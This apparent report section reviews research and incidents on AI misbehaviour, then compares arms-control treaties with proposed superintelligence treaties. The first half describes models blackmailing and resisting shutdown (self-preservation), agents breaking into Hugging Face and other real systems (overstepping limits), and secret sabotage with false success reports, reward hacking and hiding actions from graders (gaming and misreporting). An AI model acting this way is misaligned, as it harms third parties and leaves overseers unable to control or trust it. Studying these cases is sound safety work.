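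In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg and colleagues had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend eight weeks considering each other's arguments. Afterwards, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. The groups were much closer on the chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which the worried group put at 40 percent and the sceptics at 30 percent. A good part of their disagreement was therefore about how soon powerful AI would arrive and how quickly it would change the world. AI has since progressed faster than most forecasters expected, which should raise the sceptics' estimates somewhat, though it isn't direct evidence about whether people can keep control.

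## What have AI systems done that bears on the claim?

For most of its history, the case that machines might resist human control rested on argument alone. By 2025 researchers were publishing experiments in which AI agents threatened people or interfered with their own shutdown. In July 2026 agents in two hacking tests attacked real companies and people without being told to.

### The experiments of 2025

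In Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), 16 models from several companies each handled email for a fictional firm. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive was about to replace it with another system and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. Instructions against such behavior made the threats less frequent but did not end them.

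The researchers also had Claude Opus 4 consider whether it was being tested. It blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 7 percent of runs where it wrote that it was in a test. A model could therefore look safer in a test than it is.

Palisade Research, a Californian non-profit, tested shutdown more directly. A model worked through simple mathematics problems until a message warned that requesting another would shut down the computer. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When its instructions also said to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100, a high failure rate for a shutdown mechanism. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the interference disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutting down mattered more than finishing the problems. Much of the behaviour therefore seems to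 have resulted from conflicting instructions.

### The chimpanzee objection

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, criticised this kind of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared it to 1970s research in which psychologists taught apes sign language and some treated striking anecdotes as evidence of grammar. One of the psychologists, Herbert Terrace, later reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee Nim and found that many of its signs copied ones the trainers had just made.

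Summerfield and colleagues saw similar faults in studies of AI "scheming". Researchers built contrived situations, and some told the model to pursue its goal no matter what. They published memorable transcripts and described them with words such as "wants" and "intends", without a theory of what those words mean for a language model. Many studies also lacked controls to show which feature of a situation caused the behaviour.

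Much of this criticism applies to the blackmail scenario. Its designers put a secret in the inbox and removed the gentler options, so a model trained on many thrillers might have just continued the plot. That would harm the victim just as much, but behaviour that depends on a plot is weak evidence of how a model will act without one, and even weaker evidence of whether it has a drive to survive.

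### What later models did

A year later, some of the same researchers published *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which notes that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail test. This is only limited reassurance because developers can train against a famous test, so the researchers looked for new failures.

In one scenario, a model works as a research agent on a fictional project to remove another model's ability to report on itself. The project's leader has overruled the agent's objection. Twelve models each ran the scenario 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one, it secretly made the procedure ineffective, reported success, and admitted the change only when the leader asked pointed questions. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, interfered secretly once. The other ten models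 never did so in their 200 runs, though all ten sometimes openly blocked or changed the work without permission.

These rates can't be used to rank the models, because Lynch and colleagues adjusted the scenario while testing it on a few of them, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 12 of its 20 runs, that model wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but these are too few runs to show whether the suspicion affected its behavior.

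In another scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked for a company founder who had paid himself $35,000 while winding the company up. In one run, it caused trouble by obeying him, sending investors a misleading figure and removing the payment from the accounts. In another, it warned the investors behind his back after he had told it to stop.

In April 2026, AISI gave models work in which sabotage had already begun and recorded whether they continued it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so 7 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 4 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did.

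### An attack on a real software project

All of this happened in simulations, but AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent that acted outside one. The agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, was working on a hacking exercise inside a simulated network when it tried to get malicious code into a public software project that had no part in the exercise. AISI had given the agents in the exercise internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Its security staff discovered the attempt after noticing unusual data leaving one of the institute's test systems on 28 July 2026.

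The agent had researched the people who maintain the project, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI stopped every run within about an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm.

AISI ran the exercise 122 times across seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in a single run. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public notes inviting others to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

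Faulty instructions explain only part of this behavior. A mistake in them led some agents to conclude that they could not solve the exercise without going beyond it, and nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, though, the agent behaved the same way with all the instructions it needed.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions three other incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests. These are weaker evidence because, according to Anthropic, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but had been connected to the internet by mistake.

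### The break-in at Hugging Face

A larger incident had taken place earlier that month at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 16 July the company announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents accessed some internal data and several credentials, but it reports no sign of tampering with the company's public models. Four days later OpenAI told Hugging Face that the agents were probably OpenAI's.

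The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking exercises. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. 198 of the exercises have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI's technical report, and some of those are probably impossible. Agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave notes for one another in a shared software store. The unsolved exercises made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the exercises the agents discussed there.

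For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They counted about 1,200 agents on the improvised message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Within hours, the agents had a way to produce the correct answer to any exercise. They held back from using it because they had read a paper about the test and concluded that a grader would check how they got their answers. OpenAI had no such grader, but the agents spent days looking for ways to deceive one, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

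The agents broke into a company to get a better score on a test, but accounts differ on what they were looking for. OpenAI and the news site The Decoder say it was solutions to the exercises, while METR thinks it was mainly clues about the grader. METR examined 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and found that 97 had written about getting information on the grader or access to it, and 89 about finding solutions or other agents' attempts. The grader was the main reason for about 60 percent of the agents and solutions for about 30 percent.

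The agents were good at breaking into Hugging Face's systems. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They went from access to one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

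### Cheating that spreads

The OpenAI incident, in which agents drew one another in, had no comparison group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides one on a simpler task. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and registered the plans in advance. Each agent had a programming problem with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code that would fail the test, or report the fault.

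| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Saw only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| Saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| Saw a cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In the same networks, with at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

Most of these figures come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

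Vaid favors the explanation that the word "accepted" worked as permission, and one result strongly supports it. When Vaid told 68 agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated without having seen another agent do it, compared with 4 of 68 agents that were not told this. But a teammate's cheat also showed agents a method that worked, which would explain why many copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected.

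Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating. In one experiment, a single cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. The study covers only programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so it cannot show how often cheating would start to spread in ordinary work.

### The objection tested on the new cases

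The objection that the settings are contrived is weaker than it was. In July, AISI and OpenAI were measuring the agents' skill at hacking rather than looking for misconduct. Nobody had asked the agents to play a villain, and the victims were real.

The conditions were still unusual. Both organisations had switched off safeguards, and some of the exercises were impossible. About 95 percent of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an OpenAI research model trained to be highly persistent and never meant for release. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it gives its customers could make such behaviour more than a hundred times rarer. The incident is therefore better evidence about what unreleased models may do inside AI companies than about products on sale, though the takeover in *AI 2027* also begins inside a company.

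Vaid addressed the complaint about missing controls by changing one feature at a time. The July incidents were not designed as experiments, so it is harder to tell what caused them. In August, AISI could not say how far Mythos 5 had believed its targets were part of a fictional exercise, and described the evidence as mixed. If it did believe this, the attack is weaker evidence of what it would knowingly do to real people.

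It is also hard to tell whether newer models are safer. AISI urged caution about its April results, partly because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. If they behave well for that reason, they may not behave as well in real work. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

The agents' motives remain the hardest part to describe accurately. In their written reasoning, many agents classed the Hugging Face attack as outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found one agent that refused to take part and others that set limits for themselves. But over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours before the attack took part in it.

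A model's written reasoning may not show what drives its behaviour, and METR could not read most of it itself. It gave the job of reading it to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that these copies often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and could not rule out that the copies had misled it.

OpenAI offers an explanation that doesn't depend on motives. It reviewed its research model's training and found that some agents had earned rewards by exploiting flaws in their environments, including one that copied a hidden answer it was supposed to work out. Each reward made similar behaviour more likely, and this behaviour became more common as training went on. The model had also learned to cooperate with other agents through an official channel, and OpenAI thinks this cooperation carried over to unofficial ones.

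### Disobedience, lasting aims and control

People cite these cases in support of three different claims, and the evidence for each is very uneven.

It is now well established that AI systems sometimes act against their instructions. Models from several companies have done so in controlled experiments and against real targets, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. Lynch and colleagues mention a case outside testing, in which an agent proposed a change to widely used software and, when a volunteer rejected it, published an attack on him to make him reconsider. Nobody has a good estimate of how often AI systems act against their instructions in ordinary use.

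There is much less evidence that AI systems pursue lasting aims of their own. The agents in July were trying to complete exercises that people had set. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, reports that the company was "fairly confident" of a similar explanation for that model's misconduct. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents at OpenAI tried hard to fool the automatic grader but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

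Vaid's results support the same conclusion. Agents cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time if they had seen a cheat accepted, and 32 percent of the time if they had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, it cheated 39 percent of the time. The habit seems to have depended mostly on the conversation rather than on the model.

The agents at OpenAI collected internet access, passwords and computing infrastructure, much as the theory of instrumental goals predicts. In METR's sample of 100, 66 gave shared infrastructure or credentials as a reason for joining the attack. The agents showed less attachment to their own survival, and some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs because the results would help the others. Their project could also outlast any one agent. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to another that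 had the same exercise and more time left. A group of machines might therefore pursue a goal for a long time even if no single machine has a lasting aim.

A model with hidden aims might misbehave only when it expected to succeed, so the lack of evidence of such aims is not very reassuring. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the American think tank IST, describes a training episode in which the model worked out how to hide its actions from a grader but left this out of its written reasoning. Researchers could find this only by examining the model's internal activity.

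Experiments and incidents have shown that AI systems have some of the abilities a takeover would need, but none shows that they could win control of human affairs. The agents at OpenAI found previously unknown flaws, divided the work among hundreds of copies and broke into a well-defended company. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own research systems.

OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing. They had been leaving one another messages since May. On 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to the test and decided they did not need to stop it. The discovery that OpenAI's agents were responsible for the break-in came a week after it ended.

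Hugging Face nevertheless detected the intrusion, largely with its own AI, and shut the agents out on 13 July. Its use of AI gives some support to Andrew's and LeCun's argument that people would have machines on their side too. OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July, and the model did not prevent it. A takeover would require machines that could survive such responses, and the incidents do not show how far off those machines are. AISI warned that in its own case the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on alert people rather than any technical barrier.

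## Do past arms treaties offer a workable model?

Kevin Warwick called for an anti-proliferation treaty in 1997, but neither he nor his publisher explained how it would work. Bill Joy went further in an essay for the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. He compared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons that states had already tried to control. He thought the new technologies would be harder to control, but that people had to try anyway.

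Building an atomic bomb required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons tended to need large programmes. Joy expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, which people can copy freely, rather than rare materials or large facilities. Self-replication made this worse because, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a robot can make many copies of itself.

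Joy rejected defences and concluded that the only realistic choice was relinquishment, which meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the planet, made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous replicators, but Joy feared that it would also attack living things. He thought that shields against robots and engineered germs would have side effects at least as dangerous as the threat, though he gave little argument for this. In 2026, Hugging Face's AI helped the company catch OpenAI's agents without doing any comparable harm, which is a small counterexample.

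Joy also wrote that the harder it is to tell forbidden activities from legitimate ones, the harder an agreement is to verify. In 1945 the two were fairly easy to tell apart, and anyone with the right instruments could measure the radioactivity from a test. The new technologies, by contrast, would be developed by companies for sale, so inspectors would have to look inside ordinary businesses and computer networks. This would take a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, he wrote, "but on an unprecedented scale". He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and trade secrets, and he wanted scientists to take something like a Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke the rules.

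Biological weapons had no verification regime to enlarge when Joy's essay came out. Negotiators in Geneva were still trying to write one, and they failed the following year.

Joy's best example was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally, which President Nixon announced in 1969. Joy explained that the weapons would take enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then easily duplicate them. That reasoning fits AI rather well, because a leading model is very expensive to train but costs almost nothing to copy. If a government builds a dangerous model, others may steal it and use it themselves.

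### The replies to Joy

Ray Kurzweil, whose book had first alarmed Joy, shared most of his fears. But in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) objected to giving up whole fields. He wrote that nobody could cancel nanotechnology like a single project, because it followed from the shrinking of components throughout industry. He argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on the expertise. It would also mean telling people with cancer that nobody would develop their treatment.

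Kurzweil did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. For example, nanotechnologists could agree not to build anything able to copy itself in the natural environment, or could design replicators that had to fetch their instructions from a central server, which could refuse to send them. So the two men disagreed mainly about how much to give up. A ban on superintelligence that left existing medical AI alone would be closer to Kurzweil's version than to the one he attacked. But a general-purpose model can become better at medicine and at hacking in the same training run, so it is not obvious what a fine-grained rule should prohibit.

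Kurzweil took some comfort from computer viruses. They copy themselves and people release new ones all the time, yet he estimated their damage at well under 0.1 percent of the benefit of computers and networks. He added that people are fairly relaxed about viruses because they rarely kill anyone, and would respond far more intensely to a deadly replicator. His argument may hold for threats that arrive often and do limited harm, since defenders learn from each one, but it is much less reassuring about a threat that people have to stop the first time.

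The philosopher Max More replied that relinquishment would not work, and that it would be wrong because new technology might save many lives. John Seely Brown, chief scientist at Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid complained that Joy described technologies racing ahead as if society would not react, even though public opposition had already checked genetically modified food in Europe. That opposition is a reason to be less frightened, but it also shows that people can hold back a profitable technology if they dislike it enough. It succeeded only in some places, though, and by Joy's account more than half the world's soybeans already contained spliced genes.

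In *Accelerating AI*, the law professor John McGinnis (2010) argued that a ban on AI would fail for two reasons. States can gain a military advantage from AI, so a country that held back would "empower the worst nations on earth". And even within one country, it would be very difficult to stop individuals from doing the research. He wanted the American government to fund "friendly" AI instead, which might help prevent the unfriendly kind.

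McGinnis's first reason is the same as Vinge's objection, and it has much less force against an agreement that binds all the serious competitors. His second reason was stronger when he wrote than it is now. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto trained the image-recognition program that started the modern AI boom, using two video-game graphics cards that no inspectors could have found.

### The atomic bomb

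People who draft AI treaties still draw on past arms treaties. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appears on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes its mechanisms as "grounded in historical precedent". The precedents differ in how much support they give.

The earliest and most ambitious proposal for controlling nuclear weapons was the plan that the American financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. It called for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onward. The American advisers behind the plan did not believe that inspection would be enough if governments ran the plants themselves. Under the plan, it would be illegal for a government to own such a plant, so inspectors who found one in national hands would not have to work out what it was for.

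Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until the system of international control was working. The Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first, and also objected to Baruch's demand that no country be able to veto sanctions. At the end of 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Joy quotes the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought that Baruch's insistence on sanctions doomed the plan but that Stalin would almost certainly have rejected it anyway. A country that is ahead will tend to offer to disarm last, and its rivals have little reason to trust that offer. The gap between the leaders in AI is narrower than the nuclear gap was in 1946, which may help.

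The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires much less. Five countries that had already tested nuclear bombs could keep them while promising to negotiate disarmament. All the other members agreed never to get any, in return for help with nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear materials and tries to detect the loss of enough for one bomb, which it puts at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. It carries out roughly 3,000 inspections and other visits a year.

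Those inspectors can tell a good deal about what uranium is for by measuring how much of it is uranium-235. Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent, most power stations use fuel with 3 to 5 percent, and bombs usually need about 90 percent. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out that an inspector in a data centre has nothing similar to measure, because computations leave no physical trace on the chips.

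In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than half a century later, nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since many countries were protected by an ally's nuclear weapons or never wanted their own. The treaty has also had failures. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while IAEA inspectors visited the sites it had declared, and the inspectors discovered the programme only after Iraq lost a war in 1991. The agency then got wider powers, including the right to take environmental samples, in countries that agreed to them. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

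A state can withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice. The world has lived with North Korea's bomb, but a treaty against superintelligence, like the one Warwick wanted, would fail if even one state defected as North Korea did. By that standard, the Non-Proliferation Treaty has already failed several times.

### Germs and gases

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons for everyone, and defines what is banned by its purpose. Members may not develop, make or keep germs or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a laboratory may hold anthrax to make a vaccine. This allows medical work to continue, but an inspector would have to judge intentions, and the convention has no inspectors.

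The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three depositaries, along with the United States and Britain. Soon after signing, it began the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the authorities blamed on bad meat. American officials suspected the plant was the source but couldn't prove it, and the full scale of the programme became clear only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

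The Biological Weapons Convention is the precedent that should worry supporters of an AI treaty most. Joy's remedy, scientists with the courage to report wrongdoing, did eventually work when a defector came forward, but it took some 15 years and he had to flee his country. The convention still relies on goodwill. Only a little over half of its nearly 190 members submit the annual reports that all of them agreed to make, and it has only a handful of permanent staff in Geneva.

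War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* attributes the failure of the negotiations over inspections partly to the technology and partly to ordinary politics. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or weapons, and the factory around it may contain valuable commercial secrets. The political causes cited include disputes about export controls and about research on defences.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows that dual use alone doesn't defeat a treaty. Chlorine purifies drinking water but has also killed soldiers, and many ingredients of nerve gas have everyday uses. The convention bans any toxic chemical as a weapon, but it sorts the dangerous ones into lists, with the tightest limits on those that have almost no peaceful use and much lighter checks on those that industry makes by the tonne. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has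 about 500 staff and inspects around 240 industrial sites in a normal year.

By the OPCW's count, its members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023 while inspectors watched. No other treaty has eliminated an entire declared arsenal of this kind. But declarations can be incomplete. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, yet OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had continued to drop sarin and chlorine. After Syria's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW listed more than 100 sites to examine, compared with the 27 that Syria had declared. Any member may demand a surprise inspection of another, but none did in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because nobody wanted to go first.

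I.J. Good's and Baruch's idea of a single international owner has never been tried. Inspections have worked best where inspectors had something physical to count. Most governments gave up gas and germ weapons, which generals had come to consider unreliable, but the five recognised nuclear powers valued their bombs highly and kept them. Governments that expect superintelligence to make them rich and secure will probably refuse to give it up too, unless they come to believe that they could not control it.

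### What chips changed

Whether anyone can check an agreement depends a good deal on what the forbidden thing consists of.

| | Scarcity | Visibility | Civilian value | Ease of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-grade uranium | Ore is common, but enriching it takes years and special plants | Plants are large, and stray particles can give them away | High for reactor fuel, low at weapons grade | Nobody can copy it; each kilogram has to be enriched |
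| Pathogens | Many occur in nature, and a tiny sample is enough to start | A small laboratory looks like any other | Very high, in medicine and farming | They multiply by themselves |
| Software, including trained AI models | None | Almost none | Very high | Perfect copies in minutes or hours |
| Advanced AI chips | A few companies can make them, though they have sold millions | Large clusters need buildings, cooling and a great deal of power; single chips are easy to hide | Very high | Takes a factory that costs tens of billions of dollars |

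Joy and McGinnis were thinking about software, which is the hardest case for inspectors on every measure in the table. AI chips are more like uranium in how scarce they are and how hard they are to copy, but more like pathogens in their civilian value.

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) helps explain why these differences matter. It classifies dual-use technology by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely the technology is used across a country's armed forces and economy. Catching violations takes more monitoring when the uses are hard to tell apart. If the technology is also widespread, inspectors will see many secrets unrelated to the treaty. States can usually tolerate one of these problems, but when both are present, an inspection thorough enough to be useful reveals more than they will accept.

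AI as a whole has both problems. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) judged that broad bans on AI were unlikely to succeed, because it is a general-purpose technology and clear lines between acceptable and unacceptable uses are hard to draw. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) agrees about AI in general but is more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence. It argues that such a treaty would benefit states so much that they would accept a fairly high risk of exposing other secrets. This holds only for states that accept how dangerous superintelligence would be. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found that governments were probably less willing to accept the burden of verifying an AI treaty than a nuclear one, because AI security was a relatively low priority for them, though it expected this to change if the risks became more pressing.

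The scale of AI training grew after 2020. Developers found that language models improved fairly predictably with more computation, and within a few years they were filling warehouses with specialised chips. Nvidia designed most of these chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured most of them, using machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, knew how to build. From October 2022 the American government restricted sales of the best chips to China, which showed that governments could use this supply chain to exert pressure. For the first time, the most advanced AI work depended on scarce, bulky equipment. War on the Rocks therefore places large training clusters somewhere between nuclear plants and biology laboratories.

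Inspectors could in principle count chips, much as the IAEA accounts for uranium, and proposals for doing so have become quite detailed. But running a computation doesn't use up or alter a chip, so finding a cluster narrows down where to look without revealing whether it is being used to design drugs or train a forbidden model.

AI training may become harder to detect. An H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second in training. A run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy about 1,900 of them for three months, and a cluster of that size is hard to overlook. If better methods cut the computation needed for the same result by two-thirds each year, which is in line with some estimates for recent language models, then after five years about eight chips in a single server could produce that result in the same time.

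Developers could also get around chip controls by learning to spread one training run over many small sites, or a country could build its own chip industry outside the agreement. Chip controls would do little once a model exists, because a thief can copy the finished software onto a few disks, and running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did. A treaty that relied on chips would have to stop a dangerous training run before it finished and keep tightening its limits as training methods improved.

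### The talks on autonomous weapons

While researchers debated whether states could agree to limit AI, diplomats in Geneva were already trying to limit its use in autonomous weapons. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members and restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), asked states to agree on binding rules for autonomous weapons by 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they repeated the request in August 2026 and warned that the world was close to letting machines target people. Ten days later, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts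 over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that US and Russian resistance was making an agreement look doubtful.

The convention's review conference in November was the last good chance to meet the deadline. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that members begin negotiating a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing laws of war already covered such weapons.

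In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) follows the text through the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, so the tone is bitter, but the changes in wording are clear. On Friday afternoon the draft still provided for negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone present could explain. This became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases were gone. The members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead.

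A group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and members will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss chairman called this "a significant step forward", Jurist reports, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief said the glass could be seen as half full or half empty. The more hopeful view seems too generous, because either of the main opponents can still veto the result.

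This is discouraging for anyone who wants a treaty on superintelligence, but the two cases differ. Autonomous weapons are harder to verify, because a drone that waits for a person's approval may differ from one that doesn't by only a few lines of software, and counting chips would not reveal the difference. Governments also expect such weapons to obey them, whereas a superintelligence might obey nobody, which would give even the leading power a reason to stop. A treaty depends on whether the leading powers believe this. If they don't, they will see superintelligence as a much better version of the weapons they have just refused to give up.

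Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. This has partly worked before. In the 1990s the same convention could agree only on weak limits for landmines, so a group of willing countries wrote a complete ban outside it, and more than 160 joined. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, announced that they were leaving. The ban still reduced the use of landmines, because every country that keeps it lays fewer. But most countries are nowhere near being able to build a superintelligence, so their promises not to build one would make little difference unless the few that are close made the same promise.

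## What would the proposed treaties forbid?

Researchers and campaigners, not diplomats, wrote the existing drafts of a treaty against superintelligence. Most of the drafts limit how many floating-point operations (FLOP) anyone may use to train a model.

Five texts show how much the proposals differ. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a short treaty that would limit the computing power used in training. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (2023) sets two limits, and only a joint international laboratory could train systems between them. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) would give one such laboratory a monopoly on the most advanced work. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI at about the human level across most tasks.) Yudkowsky and Soares's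 book came with *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. In November 2025, four researchers at their institute, MIRI, published a reworked version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the 2023 proposals and others, and found that their limits were generally lower than those in legislation. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, adds duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

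| Text | Forbidden act | Line | Who would govern | Terms for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | Developing, possessing or using a model above the line, or any AGI or superintelligence | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, regulation above 10²¹ | A yearly conference in Geneva, with an agency to follow | Six months' notice, with reasons |
| Bilge | Training above the lower line outside the joint laboratory, or above the upper line anywhere | 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | A Joint AI Safety Laboratory would do the work between the lines | Not covered in Scholefield and colleagues' review |
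| Hausenloy and colleagues | Advanced training by anyone except one laboratory | 10²⁴ FLOP suggested, falling as methods improve | The laboratory, which a treaty would create | None given |
| The annotated draft | Building superintelligence, or work that materially advances towards it | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for further training of a finished model), reporting above 10²² | An agency under a 15-seat council that votes by majority | Countries outside the treaty may not own or run the AI chips it supervises |
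| Scher and colleagues | The same | The same bans, with approval needed above 10²² | The United States and China, by consensus | Twelve months' notice, and the removal or disabling of large chip clusters |

Miotti and Wasil's treaty would have disrupted existing AI the most, because it covers possession and use as well as training. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, including those behind the most popular chatbots. Countries that joined Miotti and Wasil's treaty would have had to switch these models off. Scher and colleagues' agreement would let people keep running existing models, which makes it much easier to accept, but it would do little about a dangerous model trained before it took effect.

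Miotti and Wasil's 2023 treaty also has gaps that Scher and colleagues mostly close. It counts only 32-bit operations, a precise but slow kind of arithmetic. Developers usually train in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so on a literal reading most of their work would not count. Scher and colleagues would count either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. The 2023 treaty would also take effect once any two countries had ratified it, even two, such as Iceland and Fiji, that were not doing what it forbids.

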